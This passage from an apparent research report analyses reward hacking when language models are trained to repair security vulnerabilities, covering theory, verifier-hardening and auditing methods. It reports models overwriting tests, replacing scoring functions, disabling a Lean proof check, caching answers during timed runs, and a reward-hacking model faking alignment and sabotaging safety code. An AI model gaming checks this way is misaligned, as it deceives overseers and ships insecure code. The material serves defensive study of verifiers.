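A patch that is incomplete by mistake can be identical, line for line, to one that training has shaped to pass the check. Telling them apart requires comparing the trained model with the same model before training, or with a copy trained on a stricter check. Suppose the model guards only the text path in 10% of attempts before training and 60% afterwards, while a copy whose verifier also attacks the binary path rarely makes this mistake. The reward has then made an occasional mistake common, whether or not the model intends to cheat.

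### Which kind of patch gains

Moya and colleagues divide a model's attempts into real fixes (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected attempts (N), with probabilities p_G, p_H and p_N. For patches, H contains the superficial fixes that pass the verifier. The average reward is:

p = p_G + p_H

Shifting probability from G to H leaves this sum unchanged, so the reward doesn't favor real fixes. But training can still change the proportions of G and H.

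In the simplest case, the model has one adjustable score θ for each outcome, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_G = e^θ_G / (e^θ_G + e^θ_H + e^θ_N)

The other two probabilities have the same form. Training moves the scores in the direction that raises p fastest. The score for G then rises at rate p_G(1 − p) and the score for H at rate p_H(1 − p). Subtracting one from the other gives the rate of change of the log-odds of H against G:

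d/dt log(p_H / p_G) = (1 − p)(p_H − p_G)

Every accepted patch earns the same reward, but training reinforces the more common kind more often because the model samples it more often. That kind therefore becomes even more common relative to the other.

The formula comes from Moya and colleagues. The two examples below are separate calculations based on it, not experimental results, and show rates of change per unit of training time.

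| | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real fixes, p_G | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Superficial fixes, p_H | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Rejected attempts, p_N | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Change in p_G | +0.014 | −0.004 |
| Change in p_H | +0.079 | +0.007 |
| Change in average reward | +0.094 | +0.004 |

In the first example, both kinds of accepted patch become more common, but superficial fixes increase by a larger proportion, so their share of accepted patches rises from 75%. The model is still getting better at real fixes, so this is not yet reward hacking under the definition above. In the second example, there are few rejected attempts left to replace, so some of the new superficial fixes replace real ones. The reward rises while the number of real fixes falls.

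If real fixes had been more common than superficial ones at the start, training would have increased their share instead. Designers therefore have reason to begin with tasks where the model often produces real fixes, or to train it on sound patches before using the reward.

The calculation treats each outcome as a separate choice. In a neural network, the same parameters affect all three, so an update that favours one can also raise or lower another. For that general case, Moya and colleagues show that the share of accepted errors grows exactly when:

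(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

Here q is H's share of the accepted attempts, and each s is the parameter direction that raises the log-probability of that outcome fastest. The second term is never negative, and for fixed directions it grows with q. The first term can have either sign. It might be positive if learning to add bounds checks helps the model write real fixes but helps it write guards at the crash site even more. It might be negative if the model learns to read the calling code and stops relying on those guards. Superficial fixes can therefore become less likely relative to real fixes even when they are the more common of the two.

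Both results assume that the verifier and the mix of tasks stay fixed and that the verifier accepts every real fix. They also assume that training follows the exact gradient in continuous time. GRPO uses small groups of samples, takes finite steps and divides by the group's standard deviation, so the formulas show a general tendency but do not predict a particular run.

### How many bad patches a check must catch

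Suppose a designer adds an exploiter that catches each superficial fix with probability d and never rejects a real one. A superficial fix then earns 1 − d on average instead of 1. In the first example, the log-odds of H against G change at a rate of:

0.12 − 0.24d

The share of superficial fixes among all fixes, real and superficial, falls only if the catch rate d is above 0.5. In the second example the rate is 0.0275 − 0.3375d, so a d just over 0.08 is enough. Nearly every attempt in that example earns reward, so even occasional rejections push the reward for superficial fixes below the average. No single catch rate is therefore sufficient for every model and task.

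Both thresholds assume that the same bad patch is sometimes caught and sometimes missed, but a fixed test suite always gives the same result for the same patch. If it catches a fraction d of the superficial fixes and misses the rest, the missed ones still earn as much as real fixes. If we count the missed ones as a single outcome, the original formula applies with p_H(1 − d) in place of p_H. Real fixes then become more likely relative to the missed ones only if d is above 0.67 in the first example and 0.73 in the second.

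Varying the exploits between training rounds can expose superficial patches, because a patch that withstands one exploit may fail against the next. The designer can still run the same exploits on every attempt in a group, which is necessary to compare the attempts fairly.

### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that, in general, a designer cannot detect the problem by watching the training run, even with a record of every task, patch, verdict, parameter and gradient.

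Suppose the training record does not show whether the parser's users run the binary path. A length check in the text path is a real fix if they don't, but a superficial one if they do. A verifier that sends only text messages accepts the patch either way, so the rewards, the updates and the rest of the record are the same. An alarm computed from that record must therefore go off in both cases or in neither.

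The same argument shows that no method using only the record can reliably tell which accepted patches are wrong, even if the designer knows that some are. Such a method also cannot guarantee that it will reduce superficial fixes without losing real ones. If one of two accepted patches is real and the other superficial, the record could be the same whichever is which, and a correction that helps in one case would do harm in the other. Penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point does not avoid the problem, because the penalty depends only on the model and the verifier.

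These limits apply to what can be guaranteed, and a monitor may still work well on a particular task if its designer knows something that the verifier doesn't check. For example, a reviewer who finds the binary path enabled in the build settings has information from outside the record. Audits, covered in the next section, supply such information systematically.

### Experiments in which the shortcut grew

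*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether a weak verifier causes hacking. Each task describes trains labeled eastbound or westbound, and the model must find a general rule for the labels, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A weak verifier checks only whether the rule gives the right labels for the listed trains, so a model can pass by naming every eastbound train. The strict verifier renames the trains and cars before checking, so a list of names fails but a general rule still works.

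The researchers trained two copies of one base model in the same way, except that one used a weak verifier and the other a strict one. With the weak verifier, a gap between the rewarded score and the strict score opened midway through training and kept widening. The gap stayed near zero with the strict verifier. A patch that rejects only `n = 200` resembles the list of train names, since both encode the specific examples the verifier uses.

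Helff and colleagues also tested finished models. GPT-5-mini used no such shortcuts at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Together, the tested models used 458 on the harder half of the tasks and 40 on the easier half. Stronger reasoning doesn't necessarily stop a model from exploiting a weak verifier, although all these results come from one type of logic puzzle.

Moya and colleagues produced an extreme case with a small model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace a sequence of digits according to rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits, and every prompt contained a hint in which only those two were correct. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, but only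 2.2% were correct. Because the researchers built the shortcut into the task, these figures show how far training can exploit a shortcut that is easy to reach, not how often shortcuts arise by themselves.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model explain why an access policy had allowed or blocked a request, citing the facts that determined the decision. The policies covered only 124,416 possible situations, so a program could work out which facts mattered in each one, and the researchers could measure the true reward exactly for every answer. They then trained copies of the model on different faulty verifiers and scored them all with an exact verifier.

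One faulty verifier checked whether the cited facts were enough to determine the decision, but not whether any were unnecessary. The model learned to cite nearly all the facts. Its rewarded score reached 0.940 on unseen policies, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact reward raised the true score to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. Similarly, if a security reward checks for protection but doesn't penalise lost behaviour, a model could learn to add unnecessary restrictions.

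Another faulty verifier checked only the final decision. It gave every answer full marks almost at once, so the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 training steps. A verifier with an outdated copy of the policy did no measurable harm. It got the overall level of the scores wrong but still ranked the answers almost correctly, and GRPO-style training depends mostly on the ranking.

In ten further runs on different software, models and settings, the damage from the insufficiently strict verifier was always positive, and in seven it exceeded two standard errors. The damage was smaller in all ten runs than in the original setup, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096 compared with 0.218, and none of the explanations the researchers tested accounted for the difference.

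### Why random errors usually do less harm

Other experiments suggest that a verifier can make many mistakes without doing much harm to training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems and sometimes inverted all the test results for a group of attempts. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the model's average score stayed within one percentage point of its score when trained without errors. At 30% it was about two points lower, and at 40% and above it dropped substantially. The confidence intervals are wide. At 20%, the interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

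Inverting every reward in a group flips the sign of each advantage. If this happens with probability e, the average advantage is (1 − 2e) times the correct one, so at e = 0.2 it keeps the correct sign and 60% of its size. Inverting the results of individual attempts was more harmful than inverting whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864, although that figure comes from only two runs.

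Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe random errors with two fixed rates. The verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ₀ and rejects a right one with probability ρ₁. If R* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is:

ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) R*

With ρ₀ = 0.2 and ρ₁ = 0.1, a wrong answer earns 0.2 on average and a right one earns 0.9. Right answers still earn 0.7 more, so learning slows but keeps its direction. A designer who knows both rates can restore the correct average by subtracting ρ₀ from each reward and dividing by 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁. In GRPO, the correction has to be applied after the usual normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it. Cai and colleagues also derive a second correction that needs only ρ₁.

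The argument assumes that the verifier's errors are unrelated to the content of the answer. Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of bad patches at random. Every kind of bad patch then earns 0.2 on average, which is always less than a real fix earns. Now suppose that guards at the crash site make up 20% of the bad patches, and that the verifier accepts all of them and rejects every other bad patch. The error rate is the same at first, but a model can earn the full reward by writing only guards. As it does so, the share of bad patches that the verifier accepts rises towards 100%.

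Superficial fixes usually exploit systematic reward errors, because the same patch passes the same incomplete tests each time. Plesner and colleagues say their experiments do not model persistent blind spots. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that errors that depend on the content violate their assumptions, but report that their corrections still helped in some such cases.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error on arithmetic problems. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. Systematically rejecting correct answers in a certain format also only delayed learning, because the model learned to avoid the format. Systematically accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted answers that were close but wrong, almost every attempt earned reward by about step 50, and progress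 stopped.

In other runs, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model opened its answers with it and still did most of the arithmetic properly. When the word was "python", the model wrote code, invented the output and stopped solving the problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct verifier. The harm depended on how often the model initially used the word and how much better than average those answers scored. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which a check can put a bad patch at a disadvantage even if it catches it only sometimes.

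### Systematic errors that training did not exploit

Systematic errors don't always grow. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) on 250 short Python tasks. One copy earned reward for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105. The experiment used five random seeds and 400 training steps.

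The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points. On unseen tasks, however, the model trained on them finished only 0.20 points behind the other model, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points on that gap. Of the programs counted as wrongly accepted in the main experiment, 47.6% contained confirmed errors. The rest were not confirmed as wrong, because the larger test set also has faults.

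The share of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow during training, and the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. In the largest category, all 55 wrong programs were different, and none showed signs of deliberate exploitation. Zhang concludes that the tests rewarded mistakes the models already made. In the terms used above, these programs were honest but incomplete, and training did not shape them to the check.

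One likely reason is that each mistake worked on a single task, so the model had no general trick to learn. But in security repair, a null check above the crashing line or an early return from a vulnerable function can pass incomplete checks in many different programs. A model could therefore learn such a fix on one task and be rewarded for it on the next. This is a prediction based on these experiments, and nobody has yet tested it on vulnerability repair.

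Gupta and Joshi reviewed the literature and reached a similar conclusion, that the harm from verifier errors depends mainly on whether the model can find and reproduce them, and less on how often they occur at first. Their evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most tasks were mathematical. They found no training studies of verifier error in long tasks where an agent uses tools, which is the setting closest to repairing a repository.

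### The forms it takes in security

Many security-specific shortcuts are well documented, but mostly in finished models that had not been trained with the relevant check as a reward. Those cases do not show that such training would make the shortcuts more common.

| Shortcut | Where researchers have observed it |
|---|---|
| Calling nearly all code safe | Training, with a reward for matching vulnerability labels (*From SFT to RL*) |
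| Reporting more and more vulnerabilities | Training of a detector (depthfirst) |
| Adding a guard near the crash | Benchmark of finished agents (PatchBench) |
| Deleting the assertion that failed | Benchmark of repair tools (PVBench) |
| Removing a function or returning early | Agents in the AI Cyber Challenge |
| Filtering certain characters from the input | Tests of finished models (1Password) |
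| Denying access to every user | Benchmark of access-control repairs |
| Writing a PoC that always prints success | Benchmark of finished models (PoC-Gym) |
| Looking up the official patch | Tests of finished models (1Password) |
| Changing the code that computes the score | Training, on general programming and number puzzles |

Both security shortcuts that appeared in training concern detection. The nearest evidence for repair is the compilation experiment described earlier, where rewarding only successful compilation raised the compile rate without increasing the share of correct repairs. The AI Cyber Challenge's rule against evading the sanitizer is not evidence that a model learned to do it.

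Tampering has appeared in training outside security. Gupta and Joshi review an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which models could overwrite the program that tested them. Two of eight models learned to do so without any preparation. In another part of the experiment, the researchers first fine-tuned six models on recorded solutions, 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Designers who first train a patching model on recorded solutions should therefore remove even rare examples of hacking from the data.

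In an experiment by Wu and Tang, models tried to overwrite their evaluator, failed, returned to legitimate work, and later succeeded in overwriting it. This happened most readily when legitimate reward was scarce. Legitimate reward is also scarce on hard vulnerabilities, because many rounds of training may pass before any attempt produces a real fix. Keeping the tests out of the model's reach therefore matters most on those tasks.

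Leading commercial models tamper with checks too. Helff and colleagues cite several reports of this, including *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Models overwrote unit tests, replaced scoring functions, deleted assertions or ended programs early to get a passing score without solving the task.

### Whether reward hacking spreads

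A model that learns a shortcut may carry it into new tasks. Arunkumar and colleagues took the model that had learned to cite superfluous facts and tested it on real access policies it had never seen. It still cited almost everything. The scoring formula happened to favour long lists on these policies, so this model got the highest combined score of all the models tested, and a designer who looked only at that score would have chosen it.

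Some evidence suggests that learning to cheat on tests can also change how a model behaves in other situations. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real coding environments where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, and in separate tests it also cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims and tried to sabotage code for AI safety research. Ordinary safety training with chat prompts improved its behaviour in chats, but the problems remained when it worked as an agent.

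*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), an earlier study by Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, trained models on a series of increasingly serious forms of gaming. Some of the models then altered their own reward, though rarely, in a setting they had never trained on.

These results may not carry over to superficial fixes. In the 2025 experiment, the researchers told the model about the cheats and chose environments where they would work. The cheats were also plainly illegitimate. When the prompts described cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but no longer showed the wider misbehaviour, which suggests that the effect depends on how the model interprets the cheating. Zhang notes that the wrong programs in the leaky test suites read as honest attempts and lack this association with cheating. An incomplete length check is probably more like those programs than like an edited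 test, but no study has trained a model on superficial security patches and then looked for wider effects.

Removing the incentive to hack may not remove what the model has learned. Zhang cites work by Beigi and colleagues in which training on an accurate reward cut the rate of hacking to 3%, but the model kept the ability to hack. A low rate of visible hacking after a verifier is repaired is therefore weaker evidence that the model hasn't learned to hack than the same rate in a model that never had the incentive.

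## Auditing the reward and the patches it accepts

Designers cannot tell from the record of a training run which accepted patches are wrong, so they need other evidence. An easy first step is to have a model try to cheat on the tasks before training begins.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, did this for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a curated subset of SWE-bench. They are ordinary bug fixes in two Python projects, Astropy and Django. A task counts as hackable if its tests accept a patch that behaves differently from the reference patch. The audit has four steps:

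1. An attacker model reads the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch. It writes up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem.
2. The benchmark's own software tests the patches that the attacker rates as likely to pass.
3. A script discards passing patches whose changed lines match the reference patch.
4. Another model writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. If the results differ between the two patched programs, the task is hackable.

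With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%) were hackable. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. The rate fell to 32.0% when Sonnet 5.5 saw none of the reference patch, which is closer to a model's situation in training. Some of the differing patches may also be valid alternatives, and counting only inputs mentioned in the bug report lowers the 57.8% to 21.8%.

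Many of the patches were plainly cheats. One Django patch set the database's security certificates only when the file names matched those in the test. But when Sonnet 5.5 had to cheat without seeing the reference patch, 28 of its 91 passing patches were the real fix. For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes is often the correct one, although the model may also have remembered the fix. An audit that counted every passing patch as a cheat would therefore overstate the number of cheats.

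### Data that has already trained a model

The same comparison works on recorded training data. The SWE-smith project released 5,016 attempts that its developers had used to fine-tune a coding agent. They kept only attempts whose patches passed the tests, so the tests acted as the reward. Rajan ran 873 of these patches beside the correct fix, leaving out any whose text matched it. In 169 cases (19.4%), the two programs produced different results on an input that the bug report describes.

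A language model reviewed the 169 cases with differences and called 60 of them wrong fixes (6.9% of the 873), 91 harmless and 18 unclear. A second model, which did not see the first one's verdicts, called 56 of the same 60 wrong, along with 32 others. No person labelled any of these cases. Based on the models' verdicts, the share of wrong fixes is 6.4% if both models must agree and 10.5% if either verdict is enough.

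These are general coding tasks, so the rates do not apply to vulnerability repair. But some of the wrong fixes weakened security. One patch to a login service removed its checks for an encrypted connection and for the signature method. In a second set of training data, a patch made a cookie available to every subdomain even when the user had switched that off. Both patches had passed their tests and gone into the training data.

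The method carries over to security with some changes. Correct patches may respond to the same attack in different ways, so the audit should compare results only on legitimate inputs. For attacks, it should check whether the program still breaks the security rule. The probing script would also need hostile inputs, such as a long message through the parser's binary path. The audit also depends on a sound reference patch. *DeepDiff* (2026) points out that no such patch exists when developers repair a new vulnerability, so the audit suits training tasks better than merge gates.

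A designer can also test a verifier without an attacker model. For a set of scientific tasks, Rajan scaled or shuffled the numbers in correct outputs and ran the altered outputs through the graders. Five of 40 graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong, and the attacker models had not broken any of those five. For the parser, the designer could damage the reference patch by changing the limit from 64 to 65, or by moving the check so that it runs only on the text path. The verifier should reject both versions.

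### New tests need testing too

When an audit finds a wrong patch that the tests accept, the obvious repair is to add a test that the patch fails. Language models often write such tests badly. In Rajan's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 111 tests, and 105 of them gave a clear result on the reference patch. The reference patch failed 65 of those 105 (61.9%). One test required an HTML function to decode special characters when the function is supposed to encode them.

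A language model then judged whether each test would catch the wrong patch it was meant for. Across four versions of the experiment, it gave 92 positive verdicts. Running the tests could check 61 of them, and 30 were wrong. In 14 cases the test failed on the reference patch, and in 16 it passed on both the reference patch and the wrong one. In one version, the judge rated 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only 1. Model judges can also misjudge patches. Rajan cites work by Trad and colleagues in which a model judge detected malicious repairs with 55.4% accuracy.

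A better rule is to run every new test on both patches and keep it only if the reference patch passes and the wrong patch fails. A later version of the pipeline followed this rule and produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the SWE-smith data. However, the reference is the only correct patch the rule checks, so an overly specific test could still reject other correct patches.

Careful manual repair doesn't remove every gap either. Maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, another coding benchmark. Rajan then sampled 100 of the remaining tasks and found 23 that still accepted a cheat. In one, a security option was supposed to reject untrusted arguments, but the tests accepted a patch that rejected only the two arguments used in the tests.

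### Hardening the verifier

New tests may not help if the model can interfere with the program that runs them. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, automated the search for such weaknesses and their repair. Their system first moves the verifier into a separate sandbox. It runs a reference solution to see which files a solution changes, and uses the result to decide which files to copy from the agent's workspace for scoring. It then repeats three steps for up to 15 rounds:

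1. **Attack.** A model reads the verifier's code and has three attempts to earn the full reward without doing the task. A judge sets aside any attempt that turns out to be a legitimate solution.
2. **Repair.** A second model changes the verifier, the agent's workspace or the list of copied files to stop the cheat.
3. **Validation.** The system accepts the repair only if it passes three checks. A reviewing model must find that the repair has not weakened the tests or changed the task, all the stored legitimate solutions must still pass, and a model that has seen only the task must be able to solve it afresh.

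The fresh attempt can expose problems that stored solutions miss. In a task to build an image classifier, all 11 stored solutions still passed after one repair, but the repaired task no longer copied a file that a new solution needed. The fresh attempt failed, so the repairing model added the file back and kept its defence against the cheat.

A relatively weak model, GPT-5.6-Luna, hardened 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The researchers then told a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, to cheat on them. The table gives the percentage of its attempts that succeeded:

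| State of the verifier | Cheating without seeing the verifier | Cheating after reading the verifier | Solving the task legitimately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Separate sandbox only | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Fully hardened | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| Hardened without validation | 7.5% | 57.5% | 71.2% |

The last row looks safest against cheating, but the verifier also rejected many legitimate solutions.

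The 63.1% measures how much remained exploitable after hardening. When Opus 5 could read the verifier, it found at least one working cheat in three attempts on 71.6% of the tasks. A model in training normally cannot read the verifier and is not told to cheat, but it makes many more attempts and learns from each reward. Hardening therefore makes shortcuts harder to reach but does not rule them out. Zeng and colleagues have not yet trained a model on the hardened tasks.

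Vulnerability repair is also hard to verify because the verifier has to run code that the model wrote. KernelBench tasks, in which the model writes fast routines for graphics processors, have the same problem. Hardening these tasks reduced Opus 5's attack success rate from 93.1% to zero when it couldn't see the verifier, but only from 98.1% to 81.1% when it could. In one task, the attacker first overwrote the saved correct answers. After the task had been repaired several times, the attacker computed the right answer once and returned the stored copy during the timed runs. A model could similarly write a patch that tries to detect test runs and makes the program behave safely only during them.

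The loop is also poorly suited to catching honest but incomplete patches. Its attacker searches for ways to avoid the task, whereas a length check added only to the parser's text path looks like a real attempt at the fix. If the judge misclassifies that patch as a legitimate solution, the repairing model gets no signal that the verifier needs a test of the binary path.

### Correcting the training run

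Some errors will get past any verifier prepared in advance, so a designer can also audit accepted patches while the model trains to find out whether they are correct. Moya and colleagues propose a method for using the audit results called projected audit correction.

Let g be the direction in the model's parameters that raises the average reward fastest, and h the direction that raises the probability of accepted errors fastest. The method adds this correction to the ordinary update:

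u = −λ (h − (g·h / ‖g‖²) g)

The number λ sets the strength of the correction. Moving against h makes accepted errors less likely, but it could also make real fixes less likely, because both depend on the same parameters. The second term in the brackets removes the part of h that lies along g, so the correction doesn't change how fast the average reward grows at that moment. Since the average reward is the probability of real fixes plus the probability of accepted errors, any reduction in errors from the correction produces an equal gain in real fixes.

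In the second example from the previous section, real fixes fell at a rate of 0.004 while superficial fixes rose at 0.007. With a full audit and λ = 0.5, real fixes rise at 0.019 and superficial fixes fall at 0.015, while the average reward still rises at 0.004.

The method needs labels only for a random sample of accepted patches. If the auditor checks each accepted patch with probability ρ, each error found counts as 1/ρ errors (four if ρ is 0.25), so the estimate of h is right on average. Giving the audited errors zero reward without this weighting would be weaker, because at ρ = 0.25 it would catch superficial fixes at a rate of only 0.25. In the first example in the previous section, the share of superficial fixes began to fall only when that rate was above 0.5.

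Moya and colleagues tested the correction on their digit-replacement task, where the initial model gave correct answers 30.5% of the time. Ordinary GRPO reduced this to 2.2%. The corrected model reached 97.2% when every accepted answer was audited and 95.2% when only a quarter were. The smaller audit used about 72 labels per run instead of 293.

Most of that improvement seems to come from the labels, not the projection. Subtracting h without removing the part along g reached 98.4% with full auditing. The projected version was ahead early in training, with 85.0% correct after five rounds compared with 65.6%, but had no advantage at the end.

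The experiment was far from vulnerability repair because it used a very small model and a computer could label every answer exactly. If an auditor overlooked the parser's binary path and labeled an incomplete patch correct, the correction would not fix that mistake. If the auditor wrongly rejected real fixes, the correction would make the model less likely to produce them. Sparse audits give noisy estimates, so a single update may move the model in the wrong direction. The theoretical guarantee also assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer.

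Labeling patches would take far more time. If a training run accepts 4,000 patches and the designer audits a quarter of them at half an hour each, the audit would take 500 hours. Models can do some of this work. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had language models apply written rules to label 90 plausible patches, then had three people check 30 each.

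Smaller random audits are still useful for monitoring. If a reliable auditor finds no bad patches among 60 accepted ones, the true share of bad patches is unlikely to be above about 5%. Repeating the audit during training would show whether that share is rising, which the reward cannot show.

### How reliable are human reviewers?

Experts catch errors that tests miss, as they did when they reviewed patches for AI Cyber Challenge vulnerabilities, but it is less clear how many errors they overlook. Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) designed a relevant experiment in *Helpful or Harmful?*, although it tests how people repair code with a model's help, not how they judge finished patches.

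Each participant repairs four vulnerable Python programs, two by hand and two with a chat assistant. Participants can run a set of visible tests as often as they like. After the final submission, hidden tests try other ways to exploit the flaw. A patch counts as a "fake fix" if it passes the visible functional tests but fails any security test.

So far only a pilot has results, from eight PhD students using GPT-4o mini with a limit of 20 minutes per program:

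| | By hand | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 16 | 16 |
| Passed functional and security tests | 7 | 8 |
| Fake fixes | 2 | 0 |
| Average time | 15.6 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

The researchers had predicted more fake fixes with the assistant. The pilot found fewer, but the difference was not statistically significant. Results from the main study, with 60 freelance developers, have not yet been reported. The participants' comments are more relevant to auditing. Many knew little about the systems involved and trusted the assistant's output with little checking.

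Biolo and colleagues also review earlier experiments on writing new code with and without an AI assistant. Sandoval and colleagues studied 58 participants and found only marginal differences in security. Perry and colleagues studied 47 and found that people with an assistant wrote less secure code on four of five tasks but rated it as more secure. A reviewer's confidence is therefore not enough to show that a patch is sound.

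A maintainer's decision to merge a patch does not show that the patch is secure. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that maintainers often judge AI contributions by the completeness of their tests and the quality of their code. A training team could measure how reliable its auditors are by adding patches already known to be superficial to the ones they review and counting how many they catch.

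### Proving that a patch works

A proof that covers every input starts from a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. For the parser's `copy_body`, a specification might have three parts:

- For every n, the routine writes only inside the 64 bytes of `body`.
- If n is at most 64, `body` then holds the first n bytes of the message.
- If n is above 64, the routine rejects the message.

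A length check in `copy_body` meets all three parts, and the proof covers both the text and binary paths. A check in only the text path fails the first part, and a parser that rejects every message fails the second. If the designer had written only the first part, the parser that rejects every message would have a valid security proof.

A proof may also rest on an assumption that is false in the real program. This one would probably assume that the message contains n bytes. An attacker could send 10 bytes and state a length of 60. The routine would stay within `body`, but it would copy 50 bytes of whatever followed the message in memory, and the program might later reveal them. To rule this out, someone would have to prove that both callers compare the stated length with the actual one.

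A patch can satisfy a wrong specification and still leave the code vulnerable. In 2016, the plexus-utils developers required a file's path to begin with the same characters as the target folder's path. If they had written that rule as a specification, their faulty patch would have satisfied it for every possible path. A model that writes its own specification could also earn reward by choosing a weak one, so the designer should set the specification in advance.

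The program that checks the proof needs protection too. In one Terminal-Bench task, the solution had to include a proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Rajan reports that an attacker model read the grader and then disabled the check by Lean's kernel, the core program that validates proofs. The grader accepted the result.

Symbolic execution is an alternative to a full proof, and *Red Teaming Program Repair Agents* (2025) recommends it for the new branches in a patch. The technique treats the input as unknown and works out which values lead to each branch. For a patch that rejects only n = 200, it would show that every other oversized message still reaches the copy.

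*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites systems that combine language models with formal verification or static analysis, but warns that checks on the finished code reduce the risk without removing it. No study cited here has used proofs as the reward for training a model to repair vulnerabilities. It is not yet known how often a model could earn such a reward or how much effort the specifications would take.

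### Making the flaw impossible to write

A patch can also replace an unsafe operation with one that does not allow the flaw. Languages such as Java check that every array access is within bounds, as does ordinary Rust code. If the parser were written in ordinary Rust, copying 200 bytes into a 64-byte buffer would stop the program instead of overwriting memory. This protects every buffer in that code, including those with flaws that nobody has reported.

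The protection covers only the rule that the language enforces. An attacker might still shut the parser down with an oversized message. The language also does not control which staff may change a prescription or which folder an archive may write to. The plexus-utils flaw occurred in Java, which already guards against illegal memory writes. The repair with `Path` objects described earlier removes that mistake.

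A verifier can check this kind of repair by searching the whole program for the old unsafe operation, as long as the model cannot hide it under another name. But replacing the operation throughout a program requires more changes than adding a single length check, so the reward needs stronger tests of legitimate behaviour.

### Comparing the costs and the gaps

| Method | Cost | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
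|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing the tasks | About $60 in model fees to check 49 tasks and 873 training patches | Wrong patches that the tests accept | Wrong patches that the attacker and probing script do not try |
| Hardening the verifier | About $1.45 per Terminal Bench task and $4.42 per KernelBench task, excluding some model calls | Tampering and other ways to avoid the task | Honest but incomplete patches that look legitimate |
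| Auditing accepted patches | 72 labels in a small experiment, and probably hundreds of expert hours for a large run | Errors that become common during training | Errors that the auditor also overlooks |
| Proving the patch | Mostly the work of writing specifications and proofs, with no comparable price | Every violation of the specification | Missing rules and false assumptions |

The first two methods take little enough work to use on every task before training, and that work doesn't grow with the number of attempts. Audits take more work as the run gets longer, so a designer might concentrate them on the kinds of patch whose frequency is rising fastest, while still giving every accepted patch some chance of selection. Proofs make most sense for small routines that many parts of a program share, such as `copy_body`, because one specification protects several paths.

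When an auditor finds a bad patch, the designer can turn the failure into a new test, check that the reference patch passes it, and add it to the verifier. The verifier then catches every later patch with the same error without another review. The designer should keep some of these tests out of training as held-out exploits.
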